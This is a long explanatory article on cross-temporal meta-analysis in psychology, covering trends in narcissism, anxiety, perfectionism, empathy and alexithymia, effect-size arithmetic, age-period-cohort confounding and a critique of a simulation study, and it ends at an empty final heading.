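# Cross-temporal meta-analyses of psychological effects that changed over decades

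## What it means for a psychological effect to change over time

A cross-temporal meta-analysis pools many studies that used the same measure in different years, to estimate how the average result changed over time. Psychologists use it, along with repeated experiments and surveys, to study whether people today think, feel and behave differently from people a few decades ago.

In the Asch experiment, a participant judges the length of lines after hearing everyone else in the group give the same wrong answer. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) reported that students accepted the group's wrong answer in 36.8 percent of their judgments. Psychologists have rerun the experiment many times since, partly to see whether people still conform as much.

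The Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI) is a questionnaire that measures narcissistic traits on a scale from 0 to 40. For each of its 40 items, respondents must choose between two statements. *A Farewell to the Narcissism Epidemic* (Oberleiter, Stickel and Pietschnig, 2024) pooled 1,105 studies from 1982 to 2023 and found that NPI scores fell, although rising scores among American students had once prompted talk of a "narcissism epidemic".

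### Pooled averages, standard deviations and d

A meta-analysis combines separate studies of one question into a single estimate. Estimates from large studies are usually closer to the true value than those from small ones, so analysts give them more weight. In an invented example, two teams gave students the Narcissistic Personality Inventory in 1985. One team tested 100 students and got an average of 14; the other tested 300 and got 16. The pooled average is (100 × 14 + 300 × 16) / 400 = 15.5, which is closer to the larger study's result. If the same calculation for 2005 gives 17.6, the average has risen by 2.1 points.

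Whether 2.1 points is a large difference depends on how much students' scores vary within a single year. The standard deviation (SD) measures this spread, and d is the difference between two averages divided by the SD. If the SD is 7 points, d is 2.1 / 7 = 0.3. If the scores also follow a bell curve, about 62 percent of the 2005 students scored above the 1985 average, compared with 50 percent of the 1985 students. The two groups' scores still overlap by nearly 90 percent, so we can't reliably tell from one student's score which year the student came from.

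Some trends in this literature are much larger. Jean Twenge's *The age of anxiety* (2000) found that the anxiety scores of American college students and children rose by almost one SD between 1952 and 1993. A rise of exactly one SD would put 84 percent of the later group above the earlier average. Even so, Twenge estimated that the change over time accounted for only about 20 percent of the variation in anxiety, so most of the variation was among people of the same era.

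Researchers often report a trend as a correlation between the year and the average score. This number is easy to misread because it is an ecological correlation, meaning a correlation between group averages, which is usually much larger than the same correlation between individuals. If the average of the invented NPI scores rises by the same amount every year from 15.5 to 17.6, and each year has the same number of students, the correlation between year and average score is 1, but the correlation between year and individual students' scores is about 0.09.

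In the invented example, the two studies from 1985 came out 2 points apart, and with samples of that size chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about once in 75 tries. Heterogeneity is variation between studies beyond what chance in sampling people would produce. Here it probably means that the two teams tested different sorts of students, or tested them in different ways. The gap is also about as large as the change in the yearly average over two decades, which is a reason to be careful with the trend.

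### A changed average and a changed effect

The NPI trend is a change in students' average self-reported narcissism. Asch measured how much group pressure changes people's answers, which requires comparing two conditions.

Groups of seven to nine young men sat in a classroom and took turns saying aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one man in each group were working with the experimenter, and they gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The experiment tested 123 students from three colleges and universities, one per group. People matching such lines under ordinary conditions make mistakes less than 1 percent of the time, but under group pressure the students made mistakes 36.8 percent of the time. The effect of group pressure is the difference between these two rates, or roughly 36 percentage points.

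If students half a century later had worse eyesight or paid less attention, they would make more mistakes alone, in the comparison condition, as well as in the group. An experimenter who ran both conditions could see that and allow for it. The comparison is also why the 33 percent error rate that *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) found in its own version can count as evidence about conformity, because the lines are so easy that eyesight explains almost none of the errors. An NPI average has no comparison condition, so anything that leads students to pick more of the narcissistic statements will raise it, including a looser social rule about boasting.

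An average can also change while an effect stays the same. If people became more careful at every task, errors might fall by the same amount with and without a group in the room, and group pressure would matter as much as before. Conversely, an effect can change while the average stays the same.

The size of an effect also depends on the experimental set-up. Asch's participants erred 3.6 percent of the time when one actor contradicted them, 13.6 percent with two actors and 31.8 percent with three. Giving the participant one truthful partner cut errors by three quarters. A later experimenter who used only two actors would therefore find much less conformity than Asch did with three, even if people had not changed.

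Neither kind of number shows what happened to individuals. About a quarter of Asch's students never went along with the group, while some went along nearly every time. If the overall rate fell over the decades, everyone might be yielding a little less often, or a larger share might never yield. *Talkin' About Your Generation*, a survey of the field from the Association for Psychological Science, lists this among the limits of cross-temporal meta-analysis, which compares average scores and has no access to individual participants.

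### Age, period and cohort

*Cross-Temporal Meta-Analysis* (Rudolph, Costanza and colleagues, 2019) defines three possible sources of differences between people who took a test at different times. An age effect comes from how old people are. Impulse control, for instance, changes as people mature, whatever year they were born in. A period effect comes from when the testing takes place. The Great Depression, for example, affected almost everyone in the United States, young and old. A cohort effect comes from when people were born.

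In research on well-being, a cohort effect can look like an effect of age. As APS recounts, Angelina Sutin and colleagues analyzed more than 10,000 reports from several thousand people over 30 years. In the pooled data, older adults had lower well-being than younger ones. Once the researchers took birth cohort into account, life satisfaction rose with age in every cohort. People born between 1885 and 1925, the oldest in the data, had started from a lower level.

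Year of birth equals year of testing minus age, so someone aged 18 in 2018 was born in about 2000. Because any two of these quantities determine the third, no research design can fully separate their effects. A survey that compares people aged 20, 30 and 40 in one year mixes the effects of age and cohort, and a study that follows the same people for decades mixes the effects of age and period.

Cross-temporal meta-analysis relies on time-lag comparisons between people of the same age who took the test in different years, such as 20-year-olds in 1995, 2005 and 2015. This holds age constant but doesn't separate period effects from cohort effects, because the 20-year-olds of 2015 were both born and tested two decades later than those of 1995. In practice, the method holds age only roughly constant, because most of these analyses treat "college students" as a single age. Rudolph and colleagues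 object that this ignores real differences in age among students. If the typical student's age in the samples rose over the years, part of the trend would be an age effect.

### Rival readings of a trend

If the pooled average for students is correctly calculated and higher in 2005 than in 1985, the interpretation that reaches the newspapers is that people changed. Twenge interpreted the rise in anxiety this way. Anxiety scores moved together with social indicators such as divorce and crime rates, and Twenge suggested that weaker social ties and a more dangerous environment may have been responsible, with economic conditions playing little part. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak, because many things about American life moved in one direction between 1952 and 1993, and any of them would correlate with a rising score.

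Results may also differ because different people took part. Psychologists usually recruit from a participant pool, the population that studies can reach in practice, such as psychology undergraduates or online workers. They rarely sample at random from a whole country. In the invented example, students at one college averaged 14 and students at another averaged 16, and three quarters of the sample came from the second. If those proportions were reversed, the pooled average would drop from 15.5 to 14.5 without any change in the students at either college.

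Researchers have disputed whether locus of control, the extent to which people believe their own actions determine what happens to them, has changed across generations. Twenge found that college students in 2002 believed more strongly in outside forces than students in 1960 had. According to APS, Kali Trzesniewski and Brent Donnellan looked for the same shift in Monitoring the Future, a large project that has surveyed American high school seniors since 1976, and found no link between generation and locus of control. Both results could be right, because the studies covered different ages and years. Still, when a shift appears in scattered college samples but not in a large, regular survey, there is reason to suspect that the makeup of the college samples changed.

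The meaning of the test may also have changed. Comparing scores across years requires measurement invariance, the condition that people with the same level of a trait answer a test the same way whichever group or year they belong to. *The age of anxiety* gives some reason to doubt that this condition held. It found that the average American child in the 1980s reported more anxiety than child psychiatric patients had in the 1950s. Children may have become that much more anxious, but they may also have become more willing to admit to fears or come to understand the questions differently, and the averages alone don't show which.

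What an experiment measures can also change over time. Asch stopped the session and threw out the result whenever a participant showed suspicion of the group, which happened in only a few cases. His participants had never heard of the experiment, but psychology undergraduates now read about it in their textbooks. When a participant recognizes the trick, the experiment tests something other than conformity.

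Finally, the set of published studies can change while the people, the samples and the tests all stay the same. Analysts can pool only the results that somebody wrote up. If journals mostly published striking effects in one decade and accepted more null results in a later one, the published effect would shrink even if nobody's behavior changed. This problem seems more serious for experiments than for questionnaires, because an experimental paper is usually about the size of the effect, whereas a sample's average NPI score is often a background figure that the researchers had no stake in.

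These explanations can all be partly true of the same trend, and they require different checks. Sampling one population in the same way every year guards against changes in who participates, but not against changes in how participants understand a question. To detect those, an analyst has to examine the answers to individual items.

### Where the method came from

The idea that psychological findings might hold only for a particular period is older than cross-temporal meta-analysis. In *Social Psychology As History*, Gergen (1973) argued that theories of social behavior mostly reflect the period in which psychologists write them, because the dispositions they describe shift with the culture. Gergen wanted social psychology to track historical change.

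Twenge took up that call in 1997 with two papers, one on attitudes toward women since 1970. According to Rudolph and colleagues, Twenge at first described the work as a time-lag study of cohort differences, and the name "cross-temporal meta-analysis" seems to have first appeared in 2000, in *The age of anxiety*.

The method depends on psychologists using the same well-known questionnaires for decades, for many different purposes, and routinely reporting the average scores in their papers. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* treats this literature as a record of past social behavior and explains how to read it. A researcher picks a trait and a sound measure of it, searches for papers and dissertations that cite the article that introduced the measure, records the average scores for people of a given age, and examines how those averages vary by year.

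Most of this is ordinary meta-analytic practice, and the main difference is what is being studied. A conventional meta-analysis of the Asch experiment would combine the effects from all the available studies into a better estimate of how much people conform, with each study's date as a side issue. A cross-temporal meta-analysis takes each group's average as its unit and examines how those averages vary with date.

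Other researchers have since applied the method to topics including loneliness, body dissatisfaction, general mental ability and the anxiety of Chinese military personnel. Twenge's own papers have mostly attributed the trends to birth cohort, on the view that personality forms early and then settles. Rudolph and colleagues regard this as a strong assumption. They point out that personality traits keep changing through adult life, and that current events such as a rise in unemployment can also change people's answers. A period effect is therefore just as likely to explain the scores.

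## Pooled questionnaire scores and how a trend is computed from them

An analyst computes the trend by fitting a line through questionnaire averages published over decades and expressing the change as a single effect size, d.

### The procedure

After searching for every study that used the chosen scale, the analyst decides which samples to include. For the NPI, Twenge, Konrath and colleagues (2021), in *Egos deflating with the Great Recession*, kept samples of undergraduates at four-year American colleges who had taken the 40-item version. They left out groups that researchers had selected for an unusual feature, such as clients of a counseling center, and samples that were more than 79 percent male or female. When a paper didn't give the average score, they emailed its authors for it.

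From each study the analyst records the mean, the SD, the number of people and the year of testing. Many papers don't state the year, so the analyst usually subtracts two from the year of publication. If the true delay is always three years, this does no harm, because it shifts every sample along the time axis by the same amount. Random errors in the estimated year tend to flatten the trend a little. The delay may also have grown or shrunk over the decades, which is a bigger problem because it would compress or stretch the time axis.

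The analyst then regresses the means on the year, which amounts to finding the straight line that fits them best, with larger samples counting for more. The last step turns the line into an effect size:

d = (predicted mean in the last year − predicted mean in the first year) / average SD within samples

Both means in the formula come from the regression line, so an unusual sample in the first or last year can't determine the result by itself.

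### An invented example with six samples

Suppose six teams gave students the same worry questionnaire between 1980 and 2000. All the numbers here are invented. One paper, published in 1987, gave no date of testing, so the analyst subtracted two years and dated its sample to 1985.

| Year of testing | People | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 100 | 18.0 | 7 |
| 1985 | 300 | 20.0 | 8 |
| 1990 | 100 | 19.0 | 8 |
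| 1990 | 200 | 20.0 | 8 |
| 1995 | 100 | 22.0 | 9 |
| 2000 | 200 | 20.5 | 8 |

Weighted by sample size, the average year is 1990 and the average score is 20. The numerator of the slope is the sum, across samples, of (year − 1990) × (score − 20) × number of people. The 1980 sample contributes (−10) × (−2) × 100 = 2,000, the 1995 and 2000 samples contribute 1,000 each, and the others contribute nothing, for a total of 4,000. The denominator is the sum of (year − 1990)² × number of people, which is 40,000, so the slope is 4,000 / 40,000 = 0.1 points per year.

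The line therefore goes from 19 in 1980 to 21 in 2000. The average SD is 8, so d = (21 − 19) / 8 = 0.25.

If all six samples counted equally, the slope would be 0.14 points per year and d would be 0.35. Weighting by size reduces the influence of the small samples from 1980 and 1995, which lie far from the line in the directions that make it steeper.

### The rise in anxiety

In *The age of anxiety*, Twenge found that anxiety scores rose by almost one SD in separate meta-analyses of students and children. This is the best-known early result of the method, and the rise is nearly four times as large as the change in the invented example.

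Twenge estimated that the change explained about 20 percent of the variation in anxiety. That figure fits a comparison of two equally large groups, one from 1952 and one from 1993, whose averages differ by one SD. The share explained is d² / (d² + 4), where d is the difference in SDs, so a difference of one SD gives 1/5. If the same number of people had taken the test every year from 1952 to 1993, a steady rise of one SD would explain only about 8 percent of the variation.

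*The Age of Anxiety? It Depends Where You Look* (Booth, Sharma and Leader, 2016) is a follow-up using the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a common questionnaire on how anxious people generally are. It covers 1,703 samples, with more than 205,000 people from 57 countries, from papers published between 1970 and 2010. Scores among American undergraduates rose here too (d = 0.38 over forty years). Americans who weren't students showed no clear change (d = 0.10), and British scores fell by about half an SD.

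The student trend also appeared in a larger collection, though the increase was smaller and occurred over different years. This doesn't support the claim that Americans in general became more anxious. Booth and colleagues point to rising tuition and student debt as reasons students might differ from everyone else. The American rise appeared only in samples that took the publisher's 1983 revision of the questionnaire, which replaced six of the 20 items.

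### Correlations between averages

Critics of the method correctly object that the ecological correlations in many of these papers make the year look far more important for individuals than it is. It's easy to calculate how large this exaggeration can be.

Suppose individual scores have an SD of about 1, the true average rises by 0.33 in equal steps over 25 years, and one team tests 200 people each year. The trend alone gives the yearly averages an SD of about 0.10. The correlation between year and score is this 0.10 divided by the total SD of the individual scores or yearly averages being correlated with year. For individual scores, the total SD is about 1, so the correlation is about 0.10.

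Sample averages vary much less than individuals do, because high and low scorers in the same sample cancel out. Their variance, the square of their SD, has three parts in this example:

- The trend contributes 0.0098.
- Chance in who ends up in a sample of 200 contributes 1/200, or 0.005.
- Colleges and testing conditions also differ. If these differences have an SD of 0.14, they contribute 0.14², or 0.0196.

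The total variance is 0.0344, which corresponds to an SD of about 0.186. Dividing the trend's SD (0.099 before rounding) by 0.186 gives a correlation of 0.53. The year explains more than a quarter of the variation among sample averages but only about 1 percent of the variation among individuals.

The correlation also depends on factors unrelated to how much people changed. If each team had tested 2,000 people and the colleges had all been alike, the correlation would have been 0.98, but the rise would still have been 0.33.

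Twenge responds to the objection by saying that d avoids the problem because its denominator is the standard deviation of individuals' scores. Twenge and colleagues compare this to exam grades, which vary more among students in one class than averages vary between classes.

This reply is correct about the size of the change. A line through the sample means, weighted by sample size, has the same slope as a line through all the individual scores. Averaging removes the differences among people tested together, but those differences don't affect the slope. The numerator of the formula is therefore the same as it would be with individual data, and only the choice of SD can distort the result. In the six-sample example, dividing the 2-point rise by the individual SD of 8 gives 0.25. Dividing by the SD of the six means, which is slightly less than 1 point, would give a "d" of about 2, about eight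 times too large.

### What the division can't repair

The same arithmetic can show a trend when only the kind of people taking the test has changed. If the samples gradually shift from a college where students always average 19 on the worry questionnaire to one where they always average 21, d is again 0.25, although students at both colleges worry as much as before.

If the early and late samples come from different colleges, larger samples don't help, since they only measure the misleading averages more precisely. The analyst has to add the college to the regression as another predictor, or compare samples from one college. This problem has been central to disputes over the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI), because in one data set the early samples came from different University of California campuses than the later ones.

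Even when the mix of samples is stable, d combines the effects of cohort and period. Researchers have also used simulations to question how accurately the method recovers a known trend.

### Weights and heterogeneity

Weighting by sample size makes sense if samples from the same year differ only by chance. With an SD of 8, the average of 100 people typically misses the true value by 0.8 points, and the average of 400 people by 0.4. But if a college is unusual, sampling more of its students does not make the sample more representative of other colleges. In their worldwide analysis, Booth and colleagues excluded a sample of 11,336 people because its weight could distort the trend, though including it did not change the conclusions.

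A random-effects model deals with this more systematically. It gives each sample the weight

1 / (SD²/n + τ²)

where n is the number of people and τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the samples' true averages around the trend line. The first term shrinks as a sample grows, but the second doesn't, so no sample can dominate just by being large.

Researchers have recently applied the method to Chinese students, and their work shows how much the choice of weights can matter. *Perfectionism increases among Chinese college students* (Wang and Luan, 2026) pooled 74 studies with 37,279 students tested between 2002 and 2022. All the studies used the Frost scale, which has several perfectionism subscales with answers from 1 to 5. The average SD was 0.58, and the model's estimate of τ², the variance between studies, was about 0.099. A sample of 1,000 students therefore counts only about 3 percent more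 than a sample of 100, whereas weighting by sample size would make it count ten times as much.

Analysts usually describe heterogeneity with I², the share of the variation between studies that chance in sampling people can't explain. In the perfectionism data, I² was above 99 percent after allowing for the year. I² rises with sample size, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the samples differ greatly. In the example with 25 samples, differences between colleges make I² about 80 percent once we remove the trend. With 1,000 people per sample, the same differences would make it 95 percent.

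In the perfectionism data, the true averages varied around the trend line with an SD of about 0.31 points, while the predicted rise over twenty years was 0.32 points. Two groups of Chinese students tested in the same year could therefore easily differ by as much as the trend predicts for groups tested two decades apart.

### How certain the rise in perfectionism is

Wang and Luan's slope was 0.016 points per year, or 0.32 points over twenty years. Dividing by the SD gives d = 0.55, a medium-sized change by the usual conventions, but the estimate is imprecise. The standard error of the slope implies a 95 percent confidence interval for d of roughly 0.1 to 1.0, which includes both a barely noticeable change and one as large as Twenge's rise in anxiety.

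Scores rose on two of the paper's six subscales, by d = 0.81 for doubts about one's actions and d = 0.38 for concern over mistakes. Parental criticism, parental expectations, personal standards and organization showed no significant trend. Wang and Luan write that students are setting higher standards for themselves, but the result for personal standards doesn't support this. Students seem to have become less sure of themselves while their standards stayed about the same.

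The result for concern over mistakes also depends on a lenient threshold. Its p-value was 0.083, meaning that if there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 8 times in 100. Most psychologists require a p-value below 0.05, but Wang and Luan accepted anything below 0.10 for the trends, arguing that a regression on a modest number of studies can easily miss a real trend. They used 0.05 for their regressions linking perfectionism to social indicators such as the divorce rate.

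Their reason is fair, and they print the exact p-values so that readers can apply another threshold. But a lenient threshold produces more false positives, and they tested seven trends, one for the total score and six for the subscales. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.10 about 52 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for 0.05. The real tests overlap, so these figures are rough.

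The rise in doubts about actions (p = 0.001) is convincing under any common threshold. The rise in the total score (p = 0.017) is significant at the usual 0.05 level, but would not be after a strict correction for seven tests. I would treat concern over mistakes as undecided, because its p-value fell below 0.05, to 0.035, when Wang and Luan adjusted for the share of men in each sample, and a result whose significance depends on one adjustment is fragile.

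### Several samples from one year

Liu and Xin (2025), in *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization*, pooled 89 studies of 48,400 students tested between 2009 and 2019. Their data include two samples from 2009, totaling 410 people, and 17 from 2019, totaling 11,717. Only a tenth of the participants were tested in the first five years.

Seventeen samples from one year give a good estimate for that year if they come from a reasonable mix of colleges, but they aren't 17 independent pieces of evidence about a trend. If something in the news that year made students answer differently, it could affect all 17 samples, and averaging them wouldn't remove the effect. An ordinary weighted regression treats the samples as independent, so it can make the trend look more certain than it is. One remedy is to add a term to the model for whatever samples from the same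 year have in common. A cruder remedy is to average the samples within each year, which would leave Liu and Xin with eleven data points.

In a regression that adjusts for region and publication type, the predicted average empathy score fell from 3.03 in 2009 to 2.70 in 2019, on a scale from 0 to 4. Dividing this change by the average SD of 0.42 gives d = −0.79. Both predictions are well above 2.39, the plain average across the samples, probably because they describe one combination of region and publication type. Only the difference between them is informative about the trend.

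The adjustment made the decline much larger. The standardized slope was −0.51 with it and −0.30 without it, and a slope of −0.30 would correspond to a d of about −0.46. Adjusting for region makes sense if the mix of regions changed over the years. The case for adjusting for journal type is less clear, so the decline is probably best reported as a range, from about half an SD to 0.8 SD.

Studies have disagreed even about the direction of the trend. Liu and Xin describe an earlier cross-temporal meta-analysis that used the same questionnaire and found that empathy among Chinese students rose between 2009 and 2015. It included only 18 samples and 4,082 people. The newer result deserves more weight because it has far more data, but most of the added data come from the later years, and the start of the trend is still poorly measured.

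### A straight line through an uneven change

The formula for d uses only the two ends of a straight line, so d can't show whether scores rose steadily or jumped suddenly. This problem arose in *Secular temporal shifts in alexithymia among Chinese college students (2003–2024)* (Yan, Gao and Shi, 2026), which pooled 140 studies of alexithymia, or difficulty recognizing and describing one's own feelings. All 141,723 students had taken the same 20-item questionnaire, which has total scores from 20 to 100.

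The total score rose by 0.28 points per year (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.44), or about 6 points from 2003 to 2024. Difficulty identifying feelings and difficulty describing them both increased, while a third subscale, which measures the habit of attending to outside events more than to feelings, showed no clear trend. The year explained only 7.8 percent of the variance between studies in the total score, and I² was again above 99 percent.

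Yan and colleagues then split the samples by period. Those from 2019 to 2022 scored only 0.7 points higher than earlier ones, a difference that chance could explain. Those from 2023 and 2024 scored 4.6 points higher. With a separate jump after 2022 in the model, the yearly slope fell to 0.17 and its confidence interval just included zero. The evidence for a gradual rise over two decades is therefore weaker than it appeared in the first regression. Twenge and colleagues handled a similar problem by fitting separate lines to NPI scores before and after the 2007–2009 recession.

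The dating rule matters more for a jump than for a slow trend. Only 36 of the 140 studies stated when the students took the test. Yan and colleagues repeated the analysis with those studies alone and still found a rise in the total score. This is a better check than the one Wang and Luan ran on their perfectionism data, where they kept only the studies with estimated years. It supports the overall rise but doesn't confirm when the jump happened. Under the two-year rule, a 2025 paper that gives no test date counts as a sample from 2023, even if the students filled in the questionnaire in 2022, while China's pandemic restrictions were still in place.

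## Formal analysis and simulation: what a time trend cannot separate

Even if every sample had an exact date and every college supplied the same share of the students each year, a rise in the average would still combine period and cohort effects. More data can't separate them, as a little algebra shows.

### Three slopes and two equations

Suppose a person's expected score depends on age, test year (period) and birth year (cohort), and each has a straight-line effect:

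expected score = constant + a × age + p × test year + c × birth year

The slopes a, p and c are in points per year. Take any number k, add it to a and c, and subtract it from p. The expected score changes by

k × age − k × test year + k × birth year = k × (age + birth year − test year)

Birth year is test year minus age, so the bracket is always zero. The new slopes give the same expected score as the old ones for every person in every year, whatever k is.

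Statisticians call this an identification problem. Sampling error shrinks as samples grow, but an identification problem remains even with an infinite sample, as Fosse and Winship (2019) explain in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*. In *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, Rohrer (2025) warns psychologists that neither following several cohorts for years nor testing a whole population solves it.

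Data can still determine some combinations of the slopes. In a time-lag comparison, the average changes by p + c per year. This sum can be estimated even though p and c can't be estimated separately, because the k added to c cancels the k subtracted from p. A study that follows the same people measures a + p. A survey of different ages in a single year measures a − c, which equals (a + p) − (p + c), so it adds no third independent equation.

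In the invented worry data, the line rose from 19 to 21 points between 1980 and 2000, so p + c = 0.10. Suppose another team followed people through adulthood and saw their scores fall by 0.05 points per year, so a + p = −0.05. All three rows below fit both results perfectly:

| Interpretation | Age slope (a) | Period slope (p) | Cohort slope (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No period effect | −0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
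| No cohort effect | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Period and cohort effects in opposite directions | −0.25 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

In the top row, each generation worries more than the one before, while in the bottom row, each generation is calmer but life is becoming more worrying for everyone. Yet in both countries, 20-year-olds in 2000 score 2 points higher than 20-year-olds in 1980, and people's scores fall by 1 point between the ages of 20 and 40.

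### Bends and jumps

The problem affects only the straight-line part of each effect. Fosse and Winship show that analysts can estimate departures from a straight line if the data cover several ages and the age, period and cohort effects add together. For example, a jump in scores at every age in 2009 is a period effect, while a jump that appears among 20-year-olds in 2009 and 30-year-olds in 2019 is a cohort effect for people born in 1989.

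Data on students alone don't allow that comparison, but a sudden change can still be informative. In Yan and colleagues' data, for example, alexithymia scores jumped by about 4 points after 2022. A four-year college replaces only about a quarter of its students each year. If new cohorts caused the jump, students who arrived after 2022 would have had to score roughly 10 points higher than those already there. A period effect, or a change in which students took part, is more plausible.

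### Twenge's case for cohort effects

Twenge and four colleagues argued in 2008 that the rise in American students' narcissism scores was probably mostly generational. Their two reasons, quoted by Rudolph and colleagues, were that social dominance, a related trait, is fairly stable after young adulthood, and that older adults score lower on narcissism than younger adults tested at the same time.

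Stability means that the slopes a and p sum to nearly zero. If age has no effect of its own, p must also be close to zero, and the whole time-lag trend is a cohort effect. Older adults then score lower because they were born earlier.

The argument is valid if a is zero, but that assumption is doubtful. If people become less narcissistic as they mature, stable scores imply a positive period effect that offsets this decline. Older adults would also score lower even if generations did not differ. Rudolph and colleagues cite research in which students' personalities changed over a four-year degree, which makes it hard to assume that age has no effect.

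Some of their evidence for period effects is weaker. They cite work by Bianchi as showing that current unemployment affects narcissism. But as Twenge and colleagues describe that work, people scored lower if unemployment was high when they entered adulthood. That is a cohort effect, and it supports the idea that early experience has lasting effects. Because unemployment rises and falls, a steady effect of age couldn't easily produce the same pattern.

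Twenge later gave a different defense, writing in a 2017 book that the distinction might not always matter in practice, since "both indicate cultural change". Rudolph and colleagues answer that the distinction matters to anyone who acts on the result. An employer who designs special benefits for young workers wastes money if workers of all ages have come to want the same benefits.

Twenge's reply is reasonable if the only question is whether 20-year-olds today differ from 20-year-olds in the past. It doesn't help with forecasts, and the sum p + c can hide cultural change. If p is 0.2 and c is −0.2, a time-lag comparison shows a flat line even though both effects are large.

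In 2021, Twenge and colleagues acknowledged that the design of their study of narcissism after the 2007–2009 recession can't tell cohort effects from period effects. They wrote that if the changes are cohort effects, people born between 1980 and 1988 reached record levels of narcissism and will stay there, while those born between 1989 and 1994 returned to the level of people born in the early 1960s. If they are period effects, every generation became less narcissistic during and after the recession.

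Following people born in the 1980s to see whether they stay narcissistic would measure a + p, so a decline might only mean that they had grown up. A better test would use the bend in the trend. If the cohort reading is right, scores among 35-year-olds should peak when people born between 1980 and 1988 reach that age, from about 2015 to 2023. If the period reading is right, those scores should have peaked around 2008, as the students' scores did.

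### Hidden assumptions in the standard methods

Statistical software will report separate age, period and cohort slopes if the analyst adds one more assumption. Rohrer complains that psychologists often don't notice which assumption they have made. Fosse and Winship trace this problem through two generations of methods.

In the 1970s, sociologists began to assume that two neighboring groups, such as two birth cohorts, had exactly equal effects. This assumption fixes the value of k, and even a slight error in it can greatly distort all three slopes. Checking the model's fit doesn't reveal the error, because models with different assumptions of this kind fit equally well.

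Newer methods set k less visibly. One of them, the intrinsic estimator, selects the solution whose coefficients are closest to zero overall. Applied directly to the three slopes in the worry example, that rule would give about −0.067 for age, 0.017 for period and 0.083 for cohort. Nothing about worry or history makes these slopes more likely than those given by other values of k.

This also explains why the same generation can come out higher than others, lower or no different, depending on the method. According to Rudolph and colleagues, Costanza and colleagues (2017) found this when they applied the three most common methods in research on generations to the same data: a comparison of age groups at one time, a cross-temporal meta-analysis and a hierarchical model, which estimates effects for years and cohorts as groups.

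In the worry example, an analyst who surveys all ages in one year finds that scores fall by 0.15 points for each extra year of age. If the analyst treats this as a generational difference, they assume that a is zero and get a cohort slope of 0.15. An analyst with time-lag data assumes that p is zero and gets a slope of 0.10. Both have calculated correctly, and larger samples would only make them more confident in their different answers.

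### Bounds instead of a single answer

Fosse and Winship propose that researchers use outside knowledge to set a range for one slope, then work out what that range implies for the others. Suppose research on aging gives good reason to think that growing older reduces worry by between 0 and 0.10 points per year. Since a + p = −0.05, the period slope must lie between −0.05 and 0.05. Since p + c = 0.10, the cohort slope must lie between 0.05 and 0.15.

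On that assumption, later generations do worry more, but the direction of the period effect remains unknown. If aging might instead reduce worry by 0.20 points per year, the cohort slope could be as low as −0.05, and we could no longer conclude that later generations worry more. The conclusion about generations therefore depends on how much aging is assumed to reduce worry.

Rohrer recommends this approach for its transparency and demonstrates it on attitudes toward working mothers in the German General Social Survey. It works well only when the analyst has solid outside knowledge about at least one slope. For personality, the best candidate is usually the age slope, but much of the research on age faces the same identification problem. Studies that follow people through adulthood measure a + p, so an analyst who takes a range for a from those studies has already assumed something about p.

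Roemer, Bonner and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond age and generations*, examined how much the choice of assumption matters in real personality data. They used four large surveys, repeated with new respondents between 2003 and 2022, with more than two million people in total. Personality researchers commonly set one of the three effects to zero, and the choice of which one could greatly change the results. Conclusions about generations were more sensitive to this choice than conclusions about age.

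This difference probably reflects the size of the slopes. Moving from one solution to another shifts all three by the same amount, k, so a large slope can keep its sign while a small one reverses. If personality differs more with age than with birth year, findings about generations will be the first to reverse.

Roemer and colleagues then made the weaker assumption that traits change with age in a certain direction. Under that assumption, later cohorts were lower in extraversion, openness and neuroticism, and higher in agreeableness. Over the same years, period effects raised extraversion, openness and conscientiousness.

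For extraversion and openness, the cohort and period effects ran in opposite directions. A time-lag comparison would have shown only their net effect, and an analyst who attributed it to generation could have got the direction of the generational difference wrong. These results still depend on the assumption about age. The sample of two million respondents makes the estimated sums of slopes very precise, but it can't test that assumption.

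### The simulation by Rudolph and colleagues

Rudolph and colleagues set aside the identification problem and tested whether cross-temporal meta-analysis accurately measures the combined effect of period and cohort. They simulated data with a known trend, applied the method and compared the estimated d with the true value. They reported estimates ranging from 8.4 times too high to about one third too low, and concluded that readers should treat the method's results with great skepticism.

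Each artificial literature had 25 or 50 studies, one per year, with 200 or 400 people in each study. The sample size of 200 came from the 2008 narcissism analysis, whose samples averaged 194 people. The population SD was 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 points, and the trend had eleven rates, from 0.001 to 0.050 SDs per year. Combining these settings gave 132 conditions.

To create the trend, they drew samples from a population with a constant average and added this amount to each sample's mean:

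year number × SD × J

J is the speed of the trend in SDs per year. With K yearly studies, the first and last are K − 1 years apart, so the true change is (K − 1) × J SDs. A line was then fitted and d was calculated in the usual way.

They compared the estimate with the wrong value. They defined the true change as J × K × SD, but J × K is already in SDs, so multiplying it by the SD converts it back into raw points. Their measure of bias therefore divides an estimate in SDs by a true value in points, and it can indicate bias even when the estimate is correct.

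If the method worked perfectly, this ratio would be

(K − 1) × J / (J × K × SD) = (K − 1) / (K × SD)

This is close to 1/SD, so it should be about 2 when the SD is 0.5 and about two thirds when the SD is 1.5. The published results for 50 studies of 400 people, with the fastest trend, match this almost exactly:

| Population SD | "True" change in the paper | Estimated d | Reported ratio | Ratio if the method were perfect |
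|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.461 | 1.969 | 1.960 |
| 1.0 | 2.50 | 2.461 | 0.984 | 0.980 |
| 1.5 | 3.75 | 2.461 | 0.656 | 0.653 |

The estimate is the same in all three rows, and only the second column changes. The real change was 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 SDs, so the method was off by less than half a percent.

The mismatch in units also explains the paper's main example of underestimation. With 50 studies of 200 people, an SD of 1.5 and the fastest trend, Rudolph and colleagues reported a ratio of 0.647. The mismatch alone would produce a ratio of 0.653. In SDs, the estimate was 2.425, close to the true value of 2.45.

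They also tested which features of the simulation predicted the errors, and only the population SD did. On average, the estimate was 0.468 too high when the SD was 0.5, nearly exact when it was 1.0, and 0.473 too low when it was 1.5. The mismatch also predicts these steps. Averaged over all conditions, K is 37.5 and J is about 0.0251, so raising the SD by 0.5 raises the supposed true value by 0.5 × 37.5 × 0.0251 = 0.47.

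### Where the factor of 8.4 comes from

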